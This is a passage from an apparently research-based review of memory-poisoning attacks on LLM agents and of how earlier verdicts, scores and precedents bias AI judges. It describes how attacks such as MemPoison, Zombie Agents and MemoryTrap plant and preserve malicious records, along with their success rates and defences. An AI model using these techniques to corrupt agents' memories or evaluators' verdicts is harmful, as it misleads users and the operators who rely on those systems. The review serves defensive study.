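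They then designed an attack, also called MemPoison, to survive extraction. It plants a false claim tied to a *trigger*, a short phrase that makes the system retrieve the claim when the phrase appears in a later query. A memory system could break this link by discarding the trigger as noise, storing it apart from the claim, or rewording it. The attack therefore makes the trigger look like a name, since models usually copy names exactly, and joins it to the claim in one statement that wouldn't make sense if split. Without that statement, the attack never succeeded against Mem0.

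The trigger also has to control retrieval. Systems like Mem0 represent each text as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieve the records nearest to the query. Wang and colleagues worked candidate triggers into sample texts t₁, …, t_B and looked for one that made two quantities small:

L₁ = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖E(tᵢ) − μ‖²

L₂ = (1/BN) Σᵢ Σₙ max(0, δ − ‖E(tᵢ) − cₙ‖)

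E gives a text's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the texts with the trigger, and c₁, …, c_N are the centres of clusters of ordinary texts. L₁ is small when the embeddings of texts with the trigger are close together, so a query with the trigger is close to the poisoned record. L₂ is small when those embeddings are at least δ from the ordinary clusters, so normal queries don't retrieve the record.

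MemPoison succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across three memory systems and three kinds of agent, with one poisoned record in a store of 2,000 genuine ones. However, the later query must contain the trigger. An attacker can hide the trigger in another document that the user asks about, but then the agent has to be exposed to the attacker's content twice. This would be less of an obstacle against an evaluator if the attacker also wrote the later cases.

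A malicious record can also last by making the agent store it again. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on web-browsing agents, some of which keep only the most recent part of their history. Malicious text from a web page normally drops out of that history as new material comes in. The injected text in this attack included an instruction to reopen the page before every action, so each visit added a fresh copy. The text was still in the history after more than 20 rounds of unrelated tasks, while ordinary injections had disappeared.

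Other agents in the study searched a large database of past records. To target these agents, the attackers placed the instruction among sentences on many common topics. Over 300 tasks that led the agent to the malicious page, it stored about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections.

Summarising also hindered this attack. When the agent stored its raw history, it carried out the malicious command in about 77% of later rounds. When it stored reflections or refined lessons instead, the rate fell to between 3% and 15%. Yang, He and colleagues argue that summarising is still not a defence, because a command that survives it may become a permanent rule. But they hadn't written their text to survive rewriting, and the results for MemPoison suggest that an attacker who did could succeed much more often. Reopening a page also requires a browser, which a judge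 that only reads its cases doesn't have.

Poisoned memories can be copied even without an instruction to copy them. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues excluded retrieved memories from what each session saved, so that old entries would not be recopied automatically. Poison still spread to new entries in all five memory systems they tested, for example when an agent followed the malicious instruction and its memory system stored a record of its actions. With A-MEM, a system of linked notes, new copies were present in 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison, and in 63% after the researchers optimised the malicious text. They suggest that several copies can make an instruction look like an established practice.

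### From retrieval to action

*MemoryDojo* shows that an attack can still fail after the system has stored the poison. The table gives the results for optimised text on GPT-5.6 Luna when the later tasks were in the same domain as the attack, such as banking or travel. All figures are percentages. The middle two columns count every later task, including those in runs where the system stored no poison.

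| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one task affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

Graphiti stored the malicious text every time but retrieved it in fewer than a third of later tasks. It saves whole episodes but returns only short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the malicious text exactly, but the facts it returned omitted it.

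When agents retrieved the unoptimised text, they did what the attacker intended only about a quarter of the time in four of the systems, and less often in Mem0. The researchers then had a stronger model optimise the text over repeated trial runs, using a description of the memory system. In Letta, this raised the share of retrievals that led to the intended behaviour from 24% to 64%, although the agent retrieved the text only slightly more often. Results for a crude attack may therefore be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

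A student project at Stanford in 2026 found a much wider gap between retrieval and action. The students trained a small model to write false entries for a finance assistant's memory, such as one that listed a user's rent as $1,480 instead of $1,850. The entries went straight into the memory, so the project tested only the last two stages. The assistant retrieved the false entry in 96.5% of 600 episodes but used it in 8.83%, far below the 42% to 89% that Pulipaka and colleagues found on related topics.

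The difference is probably due largely to what the memories said. The finance assistant also had the user's profile, and sometimes part of the account ledger, so it could often compare the false figure with a true one. It used the false entry in 10.7% of episodes without the ledger and 6.8% with it. An invented preference for a brand may have nothing to contradict it. The assistant in the Stanford experiment also ran on a small model, with only 7 billion parameters.

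### Stores that already hold genuine records

Many of the highest success rates come from tests where the agent's memory started nearly empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack, in 50 wordings, on an agent that answers questions about health records. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. After they added six genuine records, two of which concerned the same patient, success fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

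The genuine records protected the two models in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, they displaced most of the poisoned records, and the share of successful injections fell from 100% to about 26%. Llama still accepted almost every injection but followed the correct examples when it answered. When the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, the attack success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama, presumably because more of the poisoned records got into the context.

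Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that MINJA would work poorly in a hospital with millions of records, but their evidence is thin because they tested only small models and a single pair of patients. The number of genuine records that resemble the victim's question probably matters more than the total number of records. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, none of them about the victim, the attack's success rate on patient identities fell from 69% to 31%. On the medication data it fell only from 96% to 89%, and in the web shop it barely changed. MemPoison's poisoned record was still the top result more than 95% of the time in a store of 7,000 records, but the query contained a phrase that the attacker had chosen to retrieve it.

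Yang and colleagues tested a fuller memory by having the agent first take in about 50 past conversations. Their task series moved between domains, so the results are not directly comparable with the table above. The poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Letta, the agent retrieved the poison in 8% of later tasks, compared with 56% in the same kind of series without the past conversations, and the poison never affected a task. The 5.3% rate occurred with Memora, where 45% of runs included at least one affected task because rare effects add up over a long series.

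Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence in which the agent's own model helps give each candidate record a trust score, and the system stores only high-scoring records. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were poisoned. Every accepted record had the maximum score of 1.0, so a later check on the same score would have let them all through. Other defences, such as recording where each entry came from, don't rely on the model's confidence.

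### Outside the laboratory

Some of these attacks work on commercial products. Pulipaka and colleagues tried theirs by hand on the public web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, and planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. Because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in their main tests, these figures show that the results carry over to real products but don't measure how often a new attack would work. The trials also tested only whether the assistants stored the memory. Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock, but no study covered here measures how often such attacks succeed against real users.

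Researchers at the networking company Cisco found that they could poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it recommended insecure ways of handling passwords and keys as if they were good practice, with no warning. They reported the flaw to Anthropic. Cisco's Idan Habler calls the method MemoryTrap in a 2026 Help Net Security interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. He explains that a single poisoned memory can spread to other sessions, other users and the subagents that an agent hands work to.

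Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, where they had carried much the same authority as the developer's own instructions. HERMES also loads its memory into the system prompt, which may partly explain why it followed so many poisoned records. Anthropic's fix makes Claude Code less likely to obey a false memory, but it doesn't check whether a memory is true before storing it. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the software-security foundation OWASP, a Cisco author calls it the right fix for the path they found and asks how many other tools still treat stored context as trusted by default.

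## What earlier verdicts and scores in the context do to the next verdict

The agents in those experiments often retrieved a false record and then didn't act on it. An evaluator might be just as resistant, and then the fourth premise would be false. The simplest way to test this is to leave out the memory store and put an earlier verdict directly into the context window. Three studies from 2026 did this without an attacker. The experimenters supplied the earlier verdicts or scores, and the outputs being judged contained no attempts at manipulation.

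### Earlier verdicts on other items

Temkit asked 12 models three yes-or-no questions: whether some code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is healthy. Each question had 21 test items, seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven ambiguous. The models judged every item ten times in a fresh conversation and ten times after each of several histories. A history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgments of other items, with 90% "no" answers, 90% "yes" answers or an even split. The judgments in the histories matched the quality of the items, so bad code had received a "no" and good code a "yes". The models gave 84,088 responses in total.

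The bias score for an item is

B = P(r | history) − P(r | no history)

where r is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds. By this definition, a positive score after a lopsided history means that the model moved towards the answer that dominated it.

The average score was −0.054, which is the five-point shift mentioned earlier. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave most often in a fresh conversation. Some of those changes must be due to chance, since verdicts on borderline cases vary anyway.

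Borderline cases moved most. The average score was −0.041 where a model had given the same answer in every fresh run and −0.135 where its fresh answers were most evenly split. (The roughly twofold gap given earlier comes from dividing each average by its standard deviation.) Larger models generally moved less, with averages of −0.038 for GPT-5.2 and −0.041 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with −0.120 for GPT-4.1 Nano.

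Overall, 5 turns of history had about the same effect as 50, but in a follow-up on the code question, Llama 3.2 3B's probability of answering "yes" was 4 to 13 points higher after 50 turns than after 5. Temkit didn't test fewer than 5 turns, so a single earlier verdict might have the same effect or none.

The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, even with 84,088 responses. About 7% of them contained no clear "yes" or "no", often because the model wrote that the answer depended on something. This happened more in fresh conversations (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), so dropping these responses could itself create a difference between the two. The standardised effect (the average score divided by its standard deviation) was 0.17 in the main analysis. When Temkit filled in the missing answers in the two most extreme ways, it fell to 0.025 or rose to 0.32. Neither extreme is likely,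 and the sign stayed the same in both.

### Which way the verdicts moved

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Under the formula, the negative average means models moved away from the answer r stands for. But Temkit's summary of the results treats negative scores as conformity and describes models as moving towards "no" overall. That description would be right if B were the change in the rate of "yes" answers. The table shows what each interpretation implies, in percentage points.

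| History | Average B | Change in "yes" answers, by the formula | Change in "yes" answers, by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 | −11.3 |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 | −10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 | +5.3 |

Other results in the paper also support the formula. In one set of examples, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five forum comments in all ten fresh runs, then approved them in all ten runs after a mostly-"no" history. Temkit scores each of these examples as −1.00. Temkit also measured the probability that two models would begin their answer to the code question with "yes", and every history tested raised it.

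The third is that some scores are too negative to be drops from the rate in a fresh conversation. GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of "yes" on the code items was 13% in a fresh conversation, and its score on the same items after a balanced history was −0.30. A 13% rate can't fall by 30 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures are 14% and −0.45. The comparison isn't perfect, because the probabilities come from the first word and the scores from the whole answer, but the gap is large.

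So the formula is probably right, which would mean that models became more willing to say "yes" after any history of judging. Temkit's statement that even a balanced history pushes models towards "no" would be backwards. The average rise in "yes" answers would be about nine points, not five, because the five-point figure averages scores with opposite signs. But the paper contains both claims, so the direction is best treated as unsettled until Temkit corrects it or someone recounts the answers.

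If the summary is right, a judge that has just rejected ten submissions is harsher on the next, but if the formula is right, it is more lenient, and more lenient than it would be after ten approvals. Research on search engines, where models score documents for relevance to a query, has found a contrast like the one in the formula. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, in which the model scores the same documents after a batch of highly relevant ones or a batch of irrelevant ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 generally gave lower scores after the highly relevant batch, as if that batch had raised their standard. The precedents that Yao and colleagues used had a similar effect once the recorded decisions were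 removed.

It is also unclear how much the mix of verdicts in a history matters. Temkit placed five mostly-"no" turns among 45 balanced ones, at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and the score was between −0.36 and −0.39 each time. Temkit concludes that any five skewed turns are enough, but they may have added nothing, because 50 balanced turns gave −0.30 and −0.45 for the same two models on the same items, an average of −0.375. Fifty trivia questions and answers had a much smaller effect (−0.05 and −0.18), so most of the shift seems to come from having judged other items at all.

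These results also don't show that the verdicts got worse. GPT-4.1 Nano's 13% approval rate is very low for a set in which a third of the code was supposed to be clearly good. Even if all of its approvals went to those seven items, it approved only about 40% of them. If a history raised the approval rate, it may have corrected some verdicts. The labels are too unreliable to settle this, because independent annotators often disagreed about the code items.

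The main experiment used histories Temkit assembled. In a smaller one, three models judged all 21 items in a single conversation, so each model's own answers became its history. When the good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the bad ones, the average verdict was close to the average in fresh conversations. When good and bad items were interleaved, the average score was −0.116. Temkit recommends interleaving because it prevented drift during the conversation, but in this test it also left the verdicts further from those in fresh conversations.

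### A low score on an earlier attempt

In many systems, a judge scores a model's draft, and if the score is too low, the model revises the draft and resubmits it to the judge. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what happens when the judge can see the previous round's score. In psychology, *anchoring* is people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one.

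The study used 20 fixed texts: five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers. GPT-5.2 wrote them to be competent but not exceptional. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

- The judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric.
- The judge also saw a line saying that the text was a revision.
- The judge saw that line, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

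Making 100 calls at each of four temperature settings, which control how much a model's answers vary, brought the total to 192,000 attempted evaluations. Of these, 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
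| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The intervals are wide despite the many calls because they depend on the 20 texts, and asking about the same text thousands of times doesn't show how a model would score another. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Scores from two of the leading commercial models shifted most, while those from two of the Llama models barely changed. A change in score affects acceptance more when the original score is close to the pass mark, so Gemma's small shift reduced its acceptances more than DeepSeek's larger one did.

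The design can't show that the prior score itself caused the drop. The third condition adds an attempt number as well as a score, and changes the layout of the extra information. Every prior score was also below the pass mark, so the judge could infer that someone had already rejected the work. Any of these might lower the new score. Separating them would require a version with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the score.

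In two small tests with GPT-4.1, the researchers changed the value of the prior score and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. On one piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included the extra information, but it hardly mattered whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27.

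They tried two remedies with the same summary. The first told the judge to reason through the rubric step by step, and the second warned it to ignore prior scores, attempt numbers and the fact of revision.

| Prompt | Score without extra information | Score with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

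Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total effect, and step-by-step reasoning increased it by about half. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on the value of the prior score, but it still dropped by as much as before. At least on this text, something other than the prior score's value was lowering the new score.

The warning worked better on real data. A messaging company had 441 marketing campaigns that humans had labelled as compliant, drifting away from the rules, or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of those correctly when it had no extra information, but only 11.3% when it could see the classifier's wrong label.

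For each of the 219 campaigns that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 campaigns it had judged correctly on its own. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the false label was present. Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy even without a false label, and it didn't clearly reduce the further loss that a false label caused.

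### A false note and a judge that can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four judges would resist a false verdict when they could check the facts themselves. The judges assessed about 980 runs in which an agent had edited a database, organised files, researched a question on the web, worked in a command-line terminal or fixed a software bug. They could query the database, open the files and run code before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic checks provided the correct answer.

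Each judge first assessed a run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessments with a sentence in the system prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This sentence was true only when the majority verdict had been wrong. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
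|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 38 | 65 | 62.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 11 | 33 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1 | 24 | 46 | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5 | 28 | 42 | 62.8 |

The most accurate judge was also the most easily swayed from a correct verdict. In one run, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge counted the rows, checked the required fields and passed the run with 99% confidence. With a note, attributed to an expert, saying that the agent had definitely failed, the judge did much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the run with 70% confidence.

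A panel of three models compared the judges' work with and without the note and sorted the harmful changes by cause. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed 67% to 75% of these changes to over-trust, meaning that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then reversed it. The two open-weight judges were more likely to invent evidence or stop checking early. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the panel consisted of language models, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges.

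The judges also reversed 8% of their correct verdicts after a much weaker note, whose writer admitted to only skimming the run and thought the agent might not have finished, compared with 26% after the confident expert's note. Taking the majority of three assessments reduces chance changes but doesn't eliminate them, so the weaker note's own effect was probably somewhat below 8%.

Brown and colleagues also varied the source and position of the note, using Sonnet 4.6 and a different task. The judge had a list of possible errors, and a note claimed that the agent had made all of them. When the claim came from a domain expert, the judge marked as present 80% of the errors it had originally left unmarked. When it came from an earlier language-model judge, the share was 38%, which is the more relevant figure for an evaluator that reads its own past verdicts. Moving the expert's claim from the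 system prompt to the record of the agent's work, where the judge reads it as something the agent wrote, reduced the share from 77% to 43%.

False notes generally turned passes into fails more often than fails into passes. On the terminal tasks, they overturned 28% of correct passes but only 5% of correct fails. Bug fixing was the exception, with 21% of correct passes and 36% of correct fails overturned. On most of these tasks, it would therefore be harder for an agent to get a lenient verdict than for a rival to get that agent failed.

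All of these judges have successors, which may behave differently. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) offers the closest evidence, but it is indirect because the paper's twelve bias tests did not include one for this bias. Across five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

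### When an earlier verdict is evidence

A judge can be right to take an earlier verdict into account. If a competent reviewer gave an essay 2 out of 5 last week, that is a reason to look for faults in it. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had language models score 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with and without the score human specialists had given each paper. Including the human score in the prompt raised accuracy in all seven combinations of model and instructions, by 6 to 20 percentage points.

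When Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four scores in turn, the models' answers matched the supplied score 32% of the time, so the models weren't just copying it. A model that ignored the supplied score would have matched it 25% of the time, because one of the four scores would always equal its own answer.

How far a judge should defer depends on how sure it is and how reliable the source is. Suppose the judge believes with probability p that a run succeeded, and a note says it failed. Let L be how many times more likely such a note is when the run really failed than when it succeeded. The judge should switch to "fail" only if

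L > p / (1 − p)

An expert who is right 90% of the time, on successes and failures alike, gives L = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Opus 4.7 was right on about 76% of runs. The threshold for a typical verdict at that confidence is 3.2, so it should defer. For the customer records, the judge was 99% confident, which puts the threshold at 99. The expert's note should have lowered its confidence to about 92%, which is still a clear pass. A model's stated confidence may not be accurate, but this judge had counted the rows, which gives reason to trust its confidence here.

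The three studies answer this objection in different ways, and none answers it fully. Temkit's histories concern other items, so they contain no earlier opinion of the item being judged. A model could still infer from them how strict to be. But if models were learning the standard from examples, they should usually learn more from 50 than from 5, and for the most part they didn't.

Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random, so the scores contained no information about the texts and could have made the verdicts more accurate only by luck. But the judges had no way to detect this, so a failing score from a previous round may have been a sensible reason for caution.

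The marketing data strengthen the objection. Without seeing any labels, GPT-4.1 was right on 49% of the campaigns (48 that the classifier had got wrong and 167 that it had got right), while the classifier was right on 50%. The classifier's labels were therefore about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgment, and a judge that ignored them would have discarded useful information. GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels in the experiment, so the results measure the harm those labels do, but not the net effect of showing the classifier's labels for all 441 campaigns.

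Brown and colleagues come closest to answering the objection, because their judges could check the facts and often did. All four judges also accepted true notes more often than false ones, which shows they weren't deferring blindly. Part of that gap may arise because a judge's wrong verdicts tend to be on harder runs, where the judge is easier to sway. About a third of the corrections came from a useful new check that the judge had skipped the first time. The corrections fully made up for the damage for Sonnet 4.6, but not for the other three judges.

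An operator also cares less about whether the judge was reasonable than about whether the verdict was right. A false record can lead even a perfectly rational judge that relies on it to a wrong verdict. The more reliable a judge's records usually are, the more weight it should give them, and the more damage a false one can do.

Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts therefore also makes it miss useful corrections. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a one-line instruction not to defer to any stated verdict. The share of correct verdicts that the note overturned fell from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%.

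## What retrieved past cases do to a verdict

When an evaluator has a memory store, retrieval fills its context with the past cases most like the new one, which are also the cases it has most reason to follow. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) compares this to how courts use earlier decisions to settle questions that the written rules leave open.

Each precedent consists of the facts of a past case and the decision recorded for it. Yao and colleagues changed one of these at a time in their study of refund, warranty and insurance decisions. Their models handled customers' requests rather than evaluating other AI systems, but the task resembles grading because a model applies written criteria to one case at a time.

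### A refund for a game

In the disputed refund mentioned earlier, relabelling three precedents moved approval from none of six tries to all six. A customer of the online shop Steam wanted to return a co-operative game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. After the purchase, an update had removed the online co-op mode that the shop had advertised. Steam guarantees a refund within 14 days and under 2 hours of play, and reviews other requests at its discretion, so this one could go either way. Without precedents, the main model in the study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved it in one of six tries.

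The three precedents were near-copies of the request, each with a few details changed so that it should be denied. One customer wanted money back for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had been banned for cheating in that game, which forfeits the refund. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. The model denied the new request every time, both when these cases were shown without decisions and when they were correctly marked as denied. When they were marked as approved, one of its replies cited the similar past cases as support.

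Two of those three false approvals contradicted rules in the same prompt, and the model had instructions to decide by applying the rules to the facts, so it could have noticed that the records were wrong.

### Labels and facts

Yao and colleagues repeated this with 65 requests under nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. All 65 were borderline for DeepSeek, which had approved each in one to three of four trial runs. Every request had three near-copies that deserved approval and three that deserved denial. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate for the new request, in per cent. Without precedents, the rate was 55.1%.

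| Decision shown on the precedents | Facts support approval | Facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1 | 73.6 |
| None | 33.1 | 59.2 |
| Denied | 5.6 | 28.7 |

The *label effect* is the gap between the top and bottom rows, averaged over the two columns:

L = ½ [(44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)] = 41.7 points

The *facts contrast* is the gap between the columns when the precedents carry no decisions:

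F = 33.1 − 59.2 ≈ −26 points

Recorded approvals made the model more likely to approve, while facts that supported approval made it less likely to. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern on the same requests, with a label effect of 33 points and a facts contrast of −21. On policies the researchers invented, which no model could have seen before, the label effect was 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

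Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced its label effect on the invented policies from 55 points to 38. Some of that reduction may be an artefact of a lower starting approval rate. When shown no precedents, the model approved only 25% of requests with reasoning on, compared with 54% with reasoning off, so recorded denials had less room to lower the rate.

Even accurate precedents lowered the approval rate, from 55.1% without precedents to 44.1% with approvable cases marked as approved and 28.7% with deniable cases marked as denied. The only combination in the table that raised approval substantially was deniable cases marked as approved, which are false records. Filling this model's memory with correctly approved cases would therefore not have made its decisions more lenient.

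### Why good precedents hurt a request

Most of the facts contrast came from the approvable precedents, which lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 22 points compared with a lookup that returned no cases. The deniable precedents raised it by 7 points over the same baseline, a change small enough to be chance.

One explanation is a *contrast effect*, in which strong cases raise the model's standard and make the next case look worse. This would match the results in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, where documents scored lower after highly relevant ones. The other explanation is that the model infers what the request lacks. The approvable near-copies of the Steam request all had between 40 minutes and 1.5 hours of play, so a reader who compares them with the new request will notice its 3 hours. Reading precedents this way is sensible, but it can mislead if the rules don't make the missing feature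 decisive.

The human annotations described earlier suggest that the effect wasn't simply a correction, but they don't show which of these two explanations is right. A model that infers what a request lacks may judge the request less favorably for it, even where people would approve the request anyway.

A better test would use approvable precedents that reveal nothing the request lacks. A contrast effect should still lower approval, whereas the inference explanation predicts no change. Yao and colleagues came closest to this test when they paired each request with the near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The facts contrast hardly changed (−22 points, compared with −29 for a request's own near-copies). The inference explanation could also account for this, because for all but four of the 65 requests, at least some of the borrowed precedents relied on a rule that the request's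 own approvable near-copies also used. Those precedents could therefore still show what the request lacked.

### How similar and how borderline

The labels on borrowed precedents had much less influence, with their effect falling from 43 points to 9 (95% interval 0 to 16.5). The drop is reasonable up to a point, because consistency requires the same decision on nearly identical requests but not on requests that merely come under the same policy. It also means that, at least in this setting, a false record has to closely resemble the later case to have a large effect.

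The label effect also seems to be smaller when the model already decides a request consistently. Yao and colleagues tested 72 further requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied in the trial runs. Switching the labels changed approval by 4 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. For the requests in this test that the model always denied without precedents, the effect was −0.3 points.

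That test used borrowed precedents, though, which had little influence even on borderline requests (11.5 points). Near-copies may be able to change firmer decisions. Luna gave the same answer in all six runs without precedents on 45 of the 65 original requests, and near-copies still produced a label effect of 27 points on those 45.

Results were less clear on 24 cases that took one step of arithmetic or counting to answer, such as working out the number of days since a purchase. DeepSeek was 80% accurate on its own, 94% with correctly labelled precedents and 81% with falsely labelled ones. False labels seem to have removed the benefit of precedents without making the model less accurate than it was alone, but even the gap between correct and false labels could be due to chance.

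### A store with false records

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the precedents themselves. They also built a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies and used a keyword search to find the three most similar cases for each of 34 borderline requests. Then they reversed some of the stored decisions, either at random or starting with the cases the search ranked highest.

The damage was measured by comparing each decision with the one DeepSeek made using the correct store. A decision scored +1 if it moved toward the false labels, −1 if it moved away from them and 0 if it didn't change. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the average was 18 points for random reversals and 40 for targeted ones.

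Targeting matters because a false record has no effect until the system retrieves it. If a random quarter of the store is wrong, the chance that all three retrieved cases are correct is about 0.75³, or 42%. With targeted reversals, the system retrieved every one of the 117 false records for at least one case in the experiment. Reversing the top-ranked 10% of the store, about 47 records, moved decisions by 53 points, compared with 30 points for reversing a random half, or 234 records.

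Reversing 25% of the store by rank did less damage than reversing 10%. With more false records, a request was more likely to retrieve both a false approval and a false denial, which cancelled out. An attacker who wanted only approvals would avoid this by reversing only denials.

### Deciding the old cases again

To deal with false labels, Yao and colleagues had a second model call, a verifier, decide each retrieved case again from its facts, and showed DeepSeek the verifier's decision in place of the stored one. They tried four versions, with either DeepSeek or Haiku as the verifier. In two, every retrieved case got its own call. In the other two, the verifier first screened the three cases together, and only cases with an uncertain result or an especially close match to the request got a separate call.

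The table compares this with simpler remedies when a quarter of the labels are false. The first two columns give the deviation in points. The third gives the percentage accuracy under random reversals on 44 cases with a clear answer.

| What DeepSeek used | Random reversals | Targeted reversals | Accuracy on clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work each one out again | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0 |
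| Stored decisions, majority of four runs | 17.6 | 43.1 | 97.7 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2 |
| Decisions from a verifier (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 | 94.7 to 97.0 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4 |

Taking a majority of four runs didn't help, because voting averages out chance variation and every run saw the same false labels. Telling the evaluator to work out each past decision again helped somewhat against random errors but hardly at all against targeted ones. Re-deciding the cases in separate calls removed most of the deviation. On the clear cases, precedents helped even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

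The last row shows deviation even though the model sees no precedents, because the measure counts a move toward the false labels as deviation. False labels always point away from the true ones, so if the true labels had been pulling a decision their way, removing them moves it toward the false labels. Verifiers avoid much of this by supplying mostly correct labels.

Despite these figures, re-deciding missed the goal Yao and colleagues had set in advance, to cut the shift by at least 70% when a quarter of the labels were wrong at random. Their planned measure compared the labels given to DeepSeek with the correct ones, so it also counted the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly turned a past denial into an approval and DeepSeek then approved the new request, that counted as a shift even if the stored label had been correct. On this measure, the shift was 15.7 points with the stored decisions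 and between 7.8 and 10.8 points with a verifier. This was a cut of 31% to 50%, but none of the four cuts was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The deviations in the table come from a later analysis that scores every method by the direction of the store's false labels. The verifiers undid most of the damage from false records, but they also introduced errors that would occur even with an accurate store. With no false labels, decisions that used a verifier differed from an ordinary decision 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 15% for two ordinary decisions. With 34 requests and three runs of each, only one of the four verifiers was clearly worse than 15%.

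A verifier also takes the stored facts as given. If they are false, it will reach a decision that fits them and pass the record on.

### Evaluators that follow their examples

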